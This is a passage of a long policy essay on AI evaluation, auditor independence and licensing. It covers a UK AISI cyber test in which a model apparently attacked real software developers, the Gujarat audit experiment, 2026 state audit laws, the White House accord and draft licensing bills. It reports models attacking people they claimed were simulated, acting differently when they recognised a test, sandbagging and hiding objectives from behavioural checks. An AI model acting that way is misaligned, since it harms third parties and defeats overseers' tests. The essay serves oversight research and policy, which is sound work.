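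AISI has since begun restricting internet access more finely, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that agents can solve each task as intended. It also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. A model tested without internet access may appear less capable than a real attacker's model would be. But the software maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test, and it is hard to justify exposing strangers to a model whose safeguards the tester has removed.

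### What limits a test

The July test produced strong evidence of a danger, but finding nothing would have been much weaker evidence of safety. Testers can make too few attempts or miss an ability, and a model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported results from simulated versions of the July test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. The paper advises testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. This is reasonable, because a model's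 belief that its victims are imaginary is a weak excuse if the model can talk itself into it.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but more often remarked that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An auditor could not tell which from the lower attack rate alone. Hiding the signs of a test could help, but AISI's experience shows that doing this by making the test real is dangerous.

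Results also go out of date quickly when the model changes or people begin to use it differently. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using its Mythos Preview model widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, and that testers could not easily reproduce long-running tasks in that time. Testers' precautions can also become outdated. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

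### Can behavioural tests support what the law asks?

Seth and Sankarapu argued in May 2026 that some of these limits are inherent. In their view, laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has only limited catastrophic abilities. Because behavioural tests observe outputs, a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so the record cannot verify that the objective is absent. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when outsiders cannot reproduce the check behind it or the evidence does not support the conclusion.

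One paper compares 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access that outside testers can normally get. According to the paper, each document implies at least one claim that testers could not check with that access. The paper accepts that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as how a model handles specified inputs, and praises Singapore's AI Verify scheme for mostly keeping to these.

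The argument is strongest if the model hides its objective perfectly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass the test, then passing leaves the estimate at 10%. If it would fail half the time, and an innocent model would always pass, then a pass lowers the estimate to about 5%:

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053

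Five independent tests of the same quality would lower it to about 0.3%. Imperfect tests can add up to good evidence, but only if the model's failures are independent. A model that recognises one test may well recognise the other four, and the extra passes would then add very little evidence. Seth and Sankarapu are right that more tests of the same kind do not solve this problem, but they overstate the case if they mean that behavioural evidence can never count against a hidden objective.

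The laws also probably demand less than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. They read California's SB 53 as requiring developers to show the absence of catastrophic risks, but a company can honestly summarise its assessments, as the act requires, while admitting that it can't rule out a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer can comply without closing the gap, but they wrongly say that the act dropped civil penalties. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, so their count is best read as a rough survey. A better version of their criticism is that officials and the public may think a lawful report proves more than it does.

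Regulators could instead ask whether monitoring and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model were hostile. AI control is an approach in which the developer tries to show that they would. Testers can attack the restrictions without first establishing the model's goals. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this approach limits risk only while the restrictions hold, and that regulators also need evidence about the model. That is true, but for a model with a known set of tools and permissions, evidence about the restrictions may be easier to get and more useful.

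One proposal would add evidence from inside the model to existing voluntary tests. For example, to support a claim that its model refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon, the developer would supply a probe that detects requests for such help, an experiment showing which internal components the refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would try to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment, using pass marks set in advance by someone other than the developer, and would publish the result even if the attempt failed.

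Seth and Sankarapu concede that this could produce another kind of fragile claim. A probe can give the right answers without tracking whatever makes the model safe, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder but not impossible. They consider probes and smaller experiments feasible in secure environments for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they do not yet consider the full set feasible for models above about 400 billion. They would reconsider their position if, within two or three years, ordinary evaluations routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if pilots showed that internal evidence did no better than well-designed behavioural tests.

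Until such pilots exist, they recommend that laws separate claims that a model's abilities are limited, which behavioural tests can support, from claims that it has no hidden objective. An auditor could then certify that a model failed a defined set of hacking tasks under stated conditions, and report whether it has hidden objectives as an open question.

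## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

Even an auditor with good tests and full access may have reasons not to report what it finds. In most industries the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting a serious problem, and may attract others if it is known to be lenient. This pressure can lead even honest auditors to agree to a narrower scope, accept a doubtful explanation or describe a failure as an area for improvement.

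Auditors can also depend on a company for access. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it to, and it considered the chance of future invitations when making some judgement calls. If there are only five to eight large developers, an auditor that offends one loses a large share of its market.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules already included safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification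 every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards had not worked. Plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants under the existing system reported paying about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

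The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
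- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

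About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). The fall was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

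Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor. Repeat checks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if leniency still wins them clients, and random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the work. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether an industry would pay into one.

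### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. Their remedy is harder to apply to AI, but their diagnosis probably carries over. An AI developer has at least as much to gain from a favourable report as a textile factory does, and its auditor has fewer other potential clients.

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place. A second team could also rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, or reread a sample of transcripts. Accuracy bonuses suit measurements like these better than judgements such as whether a company's safety case is convincing. Two honest auditors might disagree about that, and if their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to guess what the checker would think instead of giving their own opinion.

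The small number of developers is also a difficulty for random repeat checks. If a public body gave each audit a 20% chance of a repeat check, and eight developers each had one audit a year, about one year in six would pass without any repeat check (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). Repeating a random sample of the findings in every audit would be better.

Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI developer could similarly prepare a well-behaved version of its model, which is a reason to make some checks without notice. The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that could fine plants or cut off their electricity. More truthful AI audits would do less good if officials had no power to act on them.

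### Enron and financial auditing

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and in 2000 it had earned slightly more from selling Enron other services than from the audit itself. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours audits of AI developers, cites Andersen's own collapse in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as proof that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. Auditors do face that risk, but it did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. When clients choose their own auditors, a reputation for being easy to satisfy may also win an auditor business.

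Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a non-profit oversight board that decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and made an independent committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any sector, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

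### Remedies for AI audits

Accreditation, in which a recognised body checks an auditor's skills and methods, would keep out firms that don't know how to test a model. It would do less to stop auditors from trying to please their clients, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. Accreditation rules written for accounting firms could also exclude small research groups that are better at testing models. Accrediting auditors separately for each kind of work, such as security reviews and tests for dangerous capabilities, would reduce this risk.

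Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. For some risks, only two or three teams might be qualified, so the result of the draw would often be nearly predictable, but it would still matter that the developer had not made the choice. Developers would reasonably worry about showing secrets to a firm they did not pick. They could be allowed to object on stated grounds, such as the auditor's work for a competitor, and to insist that auditors inspect the most sensitive material on site.

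With pooled fees, developers would pay into a common fund and a public body would pay the auditors, so an auditor's income would no longer depend on satisfying the company it examined. Fixed fees would also prevent the kind of price competition that pushed audits in Gujarat below cost. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor similarly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. New York already makes large developers pay the running costs of its new AI office, so a levy on developers is politically possible in at least some states. Setting the fee is harder, because officials who set it too low would get superficial audits.

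Rotation limits how long an auditor can work for the same client, which prevents the two from growing too close. A new auditor may also notice what the last one missed. But an AI auditor could need months to understand a developer's systems and would take that knowledge away when it left. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, probably because auditors who had to leave one plant still needed other plants to hire them. American financial audits use a less disruptive compromise: the firm can stay, but the partner in charge must change after five years.

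Liability would let investors or victims sue an auditor over a negligent or dishonest report, which would give auditors a reason to look harder. But the damages from a single catastrophe of the size that the state laws describe would far exceed what most specialist evaluators could pay. If they faced unlimited liability for honest mistakes, the best ones might leave the market, and the rest might fill their reports with disclaimers. It seems more workable to make auditors liable for reckless or knowingly false statements and require them to carry insurance. The insurer would then have its own reason to check their work.

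Auditors also need legal protection from the companies they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model, after which the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the audit. A developer could also withdraw access or threaten to sue over confidentiality. The law could let auditors report a serious danger to a regulator whatever their contract says. It could also require a developer to explain to the regulator why it dismissed an auditor, much as American public companies must disclose disagreements with auditors who leave. This protection need not cover an auditor who passes trade secrets to a competitor.

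A public body that oversees the auditors could keep the register, assign auditors, hold the fund, repeat some of the tests and remove auditors whose findings proved unreliable. Guha and colleagues recommended oversight of this general kind in 2023. The body would need staff as skilled as the auditors, and a government hostile to regulation could weaken it by cutting its budget. The evidence from Gujarat still favours combining assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks over any single reform, and somebody independent of the developers would have to run the combined system.

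### Who can do the work

If each of eight developers needed a team of ten for four months a year, the whole industry would need only about 27 full-time auditors. But these people are hard to find, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An exam that auditors passed two years ago might therefore be a poor guide to whether they can test a current model.

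Accounting firms and AI evaluation firms each lack some of the other's expertise. Desai cites an early attempt to combine the two by AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. Their joint service pairs a standard examination of a company's information controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This may suit businesses that sell agents, but an audit of a frontier developer would also have to cover unreleased models and the decisions about training them.

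Many people with the right experience to audit developers have worked for them, and auditors may lose staff to the same companies, which can usually pay more. This movement spreads useful knowledge, but it also means that an auditor may be examining the work of former colleagues or hoping for a job at the company under review. Some auditors may still hold shares in a former employer.

A complete ban on former employees would leave too few auditors, so time limits look more sensible. Rules could bar people from auditing a former employer for two years after they leave, and from discussing a job with a client during the audit. They could also require auditors to sell any shares in the companies they examine. Financial auditing has a narrower rule, under which an accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked for the firm and took part in the company's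 audit within the previous year.

Firms, like individuals, can have conflicts of interest. Desai notes that an evaluator may not be objective about controls it helped design. This could affect many safety groups, because a group that is good at testing safeguards is also a natural choice to help build them. Such a group could still do both, but for different developers.

### The audit laws of 2026

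Illinois, California and Virginia have each legislated on part of the problem. Transparency Coalition, whose staff commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, reports that all the measures below became law in 2026. Some use the term "independent verification organisation" for an outside body that the law recognises as qualified to assess AI developers.

| Law | Must developers have an audit? | Who may do the audit? | What happens next? |
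|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year | An independent third party | The duty starts on 1 January 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | No | Working groups will develop standards and procedures for verification organisations | The Government Operations Agency convenes the groups |
| AB 1405 (California) | No | Only auditors on a state register | The state sets up the register |
| HB 797 (Virginia) | No | A state commission will study a licensing system | Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027 |

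Illinois has required audits before anyone has settled who is qualified to do them. Its law also covers auditors' access, the retention of records and the publication of results, but Transparency Coalition describes no role for the state in assigning or paying auditors. If developers hire their own auditors, Illinois will have roughly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, though with more disclosure, and the state has until 2028 to improve on it.

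California has started by regulating auditors, without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Under AB 1405, nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. This should help buyers avoid unqualified firms, but the effect depends on how the state interprets "audit". A broad reading could delay small research groups that want to examine a model, while a narrow one would let firms avoid registration by calling their work an "assessment". The standards under SB 813 will matter more for independence, and the working groups that write them will have to decide how much influence to give developers.

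Virginia has committed to the least, but its commission can still consider the whole system, including who assigns and pays the auditors. The three states could end up with incompatible rules, which would be wasteful when so few people can do the audits. One solution is for Illinois to accept auditors from California's register, if California's standards deal properly with conflicts of interest.

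### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, did not sign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems more capable than people.

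Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
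2. An internal team should check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. The accord created no new legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, and Trump called it "morally binding".

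The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published a set that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
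| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The main argument for the accord is that it is quick. If the companies meet the deadlines, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's mandate begins. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as opposed to federal legislation, so the realistic alternative in September was probably no federal commitment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was a start and that the companies would not stop there. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented working with AI companies as preferable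 to regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

The commitments are also usefully broader than state law because they mention unintended access to technical systems and monitoring a model's alignment during training, whether or not anyone suffers catastrophic harm. An auditor who took this wording seriously would have had to examine the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

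Critics object that the companies can decide how serious the audits will be. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, considers legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers essential.

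Desai calls the accord encouraging but objects that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one had a thorough audit and the other had a brief review by a firm that had designed the company's controls. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. The Federal News Network commentary also calls for rules for auditors.

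Both critics make their living from audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the Federal News Network commentator audits technology companies. Strict accreditation rules could bring such firms more business and keep out new competitors, so their views on who should qualify deserve some caution. But Wheeler, who does not sell audits, shares their central complaint about independence, and the results from Gujarat are consistent with it.

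The December deadlines did not resolve the complaint, and their order creates another problem. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. In financial auditing, an independent board committee hires the auditor, but here that committee may not meet until after the auditor has started. Executives could therefore choose the auditor and negotiate the scope before anyone independent of them is involved. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

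Companies could fix much of this without a new law. A committee of each company's board could approve the auditor before the contract became final, and the company could publish the auditor's name, the audit's scope, the fee and any other business between the two. The company could also commit in advance to publishing the main conclusions and to explaining publicly any decision to end the contract early. Readers could then judge whether an audit was closer to the limited or the more demanding assurance levels, and a company would find it harder to hide that it had hired a lenient auditor.

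## Licensing: what permission would require

An auditor can find that a model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to release it. A licensing rule gives that decision to officials, who can also withdraw their permission later. Guha and colleagues distinguish licensing from registration by how much work officials do. Officials mostly record what companies file when they run a register, but they must review the evidence and make a judgement before they grant a licence.

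### What a government could license

Proposals to "license AI" differ in what would need permission:

| What needs a licence | What officials would examine | What they could prevent | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, staff, safety procedures | An unfit company building frontier models | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| A training run | Planned compute, expected abilities, protection against theft | The creation of a model nobody can secure | Abilities nobody predicted |
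| Internal use | Tests of the finished model, its access to company systems | Sabotage or escape before release | Uses the company does not disclose |
| Public release | Tests, safeguards, monitoring plans | Sale or publication of a dangerous model | Theft or harm before release |
| A large computing facility | Its customers, security and records of large jobs | Hidden training runs at licensed sites | Training at small or foreign sites |

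Release licences are the type of licence most like drug approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues that they may come too late for AI, because someone could steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally or try them on small groups first. A company might also never release a model, and sell only what the model helped it invent. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a release licence would not have covered it.

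Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may also need a licence to build frontier models. To get one, they might have to protect the model from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each training run. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing such controls in stages. Companies would at first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need approval. Starting with notices seems sensible, since they take little effort and officials would learn from them what an ordinary training run looks like.

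Regulators can license the company instead of the model, an approach common in banking. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed this for dominant technology platforms, including providers of generative AI. Their bill measured dominance by users and sales, and would have required executives of licensed companies to certify each year that they were following the rules. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a test can miss the company with the most important new model. Microsoft proposed licensing both large models and the data centres that host them.

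### A release licence from application to appeal

A release licence could borrow most of its procedure from other dangerous industries. Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model over the internet. The process might go as follows:

1. **Application.** The developer identifies the exact version of the model, the tools it can use, its intended customers and its safeguards.
2. **Evidence.** The developer submits its test results, security reviews and an outside audit. Officials repeat some of the tests, including on a version without safeguards.
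3. **Standard of proof.** Officials compare the evidence with the level of confidence that the law requires for each serious risk.
4. **Decision.** By a fixed deadline, the agency approves the release, refuses it or asks for specific further evidence, and gives written reasons.
5. **Conditions.** The agency might allow only verified laboratories to use the model for advanced biology, or forbid the developer to publish the weights.
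6. **Monitoring.** The developer reports incidents and significant changes, and the agency checks that it is keeping to the conditions.
7. **Suspension.** If new evidence shows a serious danger, the agency can restrict or suspend access immediately, with a hearing soon afterwards.
8. **Appeal.** An independent tribunal or court reviews refusals and suspensions, with a faster procedure for urgent cases.

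Updates would complicate monitoring. Developers change models often, and Guha and colleagues ask when a change is large enough to need a new licence. For medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to explore plans under which the original approval also covers limited future changes. An AI agency could similarly let a developer repair a filter without applying again, but require a new application before the model gained access to bank accounts.

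Officials would also have to enforce the conditions of a licence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 (31%) of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A company has much less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, so an AI licence might need to expire unless the developer finished the promised work.

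Much of the benefit of licensing comes before the regulator decides whether to grant a license. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies run more tests when a regulator demands more evidence than they would gather on their own. A drug company also expects to need approval for its next product, which gives it a reason to be honest with the regulator about the current one. The same incentive could be strong for AI developers, whose newest models matter most to their business.

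### The burden of proof and the safety case

The burden of proof determines whether a model can be released when evidence about its safety is missing. Under a licensing rule, the model stays unreleased until the developer shows that it is safe enough. If the government has only the power to block releases, the model can go on sale unless officials show that it is dangerous.

The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives a 20% chance that a model would provide terrorists with effective help. If the standard is "more likely than not", a government that had to prove this danger would fail, while a developer that had to prove the opposite would succeed, since 80% is more than half. Moving the burden to the developer would therefore make no difference. A licensing law meant to prevent catastrophes also needs a demanding standard of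 proof for the gravest risks.

A developer could try to meet that standard with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that nuclear operators already have to make. For example, the developer might claim that selling access to its model would not give an amateur enough help to make a biological weapon. It might concede that the model has the knowledge and rely on three supporting claims:

- The filter lets through no more than 1% of dangerous requests, according to attacks by outside testers.
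- The company closes an account after 20 blocked requests.
- Thieves cannot realistically steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

An attacker who needed ten useful answers would have to make about 1,000 requests. Around 990 would fail, which would use up about 50 accounts. The company could argue that it would notice someone opening that many.

An official should then look for the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong. Here, it is that each request has an independent chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who found one phrasing that always worked would need only ten requests and one account. The official could ask for more attacks on the filter, or require a second safeguard that does not fail for the same reason. A good safety case makes these weak points easier to find, but it can also make a doubtful conclusion look rigorous, so the agency needs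 staff who can challenge it.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes requiring a safety case for a model's release before development starts. Most of the evidence described above would not exist yet, but a safety case at that stage could cover security and testing plans, with a fuller version due before release.

### Do other regulators have an agreed measure of safety?

Drug regulators have agreed ways to measure a drug's main harms and benefits, though they have no single number for safety. Trials compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and regulators know to look for problems such as liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the list of things that could go wrong is usually manageable, and that harms are often frequent enough to detect with ordinary statistics.

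Aircraft regulators have a more precise target. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers work out which combinations of part failures would be fatal and use the parts' measured failure rates to calculate how likely those combinations are. Test flights can't demonstrate that an aircraft meets the target, because it would take about three billion hours without such a failure to be 95% confident. The US nuclear regulator uses similar calculations, with a guideline of no more than about one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

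These calculations can be badly wrong. In its safety analysis for the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly to a fault in a new flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. But investigators could identify the false assumption, and the regulator could require changes before the aircraft flew again.

AI regulators have no comparable measure. Engineers cannot calculate a model's risk of deceiving its users from the failure rates of its parameters, because parameters do not fail one at a time like valves. Carpenter and Ezell add that some harms from AI have unknown probabilities and that nobody has yet imagined others. They compare tests of AI models with the stress tests that banks ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They note that a failed drug can stay on a shelf without harming anyone, while someone could steal and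 use a failed model.

Licensing may still be possible. Drug regulation developed alongside better experiments, and the power to refuse approval helped regulators demand those experiments. For now, though, an AI agency could more easily base licenses on specific claims, such as how well a company protects its model weights, than on a general standard of safety.

### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

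OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought licensing into the public debate in May 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that he asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects beyond a given level of capability and could also take licences away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models and AI for high-risk uses.

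Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious in their paper that July. They considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if other rules looked inadequate, and warned that it might be excessive for the models of the time. They wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff. They also cited polls in which 52% of Americans in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023 supported some form of advance approval.

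Legislators mostly chose lighter measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models that present unacceptable risks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with aircraft inspection as the example to follow. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce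 Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models.

By September, a group of senators was drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to unnamed sources, because the senators had not published a text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

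A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding standards, and to require independent tests before both internal and external deployment. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, proposed federal standards with continuous testing by government and outside groups. Her proposal left enforcement for later discussion (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

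On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would also have to be on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

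Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order a model's suspension. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from an outside evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide "without deference" to either. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

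| | Who must act? | Who has to prove the case? | What happens if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release licence | Developer applies | Developer | The model stays unreleased |
| Senate draft, as reported | Government blocks; developer may go to court | Not settled in public | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department goes to court | Commerce Department | The developer can release the model |

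Anthropic's draft does more to prevent arbitrary decisions than to stop dangerous models. Its requirement of an imminent risk is a particular problem, because a model might help someone plan an attack over many months, and officials might be unable to show that the attack was imminent until it was too late to prevent it. Hashim considers the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, but better on company security and risks from automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

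Anthropic had reason to worry about political decisions, since the government had just shut off its models. But Congress could guard against such decisions without making a dangerous release so hard to stop. For example, it could let an agency suspend a model for two weeks if it gives its reasons, then require the agency to persuade a judge to extend the suspension.

### China's registration system

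China already has a permission system for generative AI. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Loesel, an analyst at a think tank that opposes mandatory review, describes how it developed. In 2022, the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. The next year, it required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Officials later began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and political content, which turned the register into a licensing system.

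The company first tests its own service and writes a security assessment. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service, and the national office makes the final decision. Companies that build a product on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure. Companies do not need to register services they use only internally.

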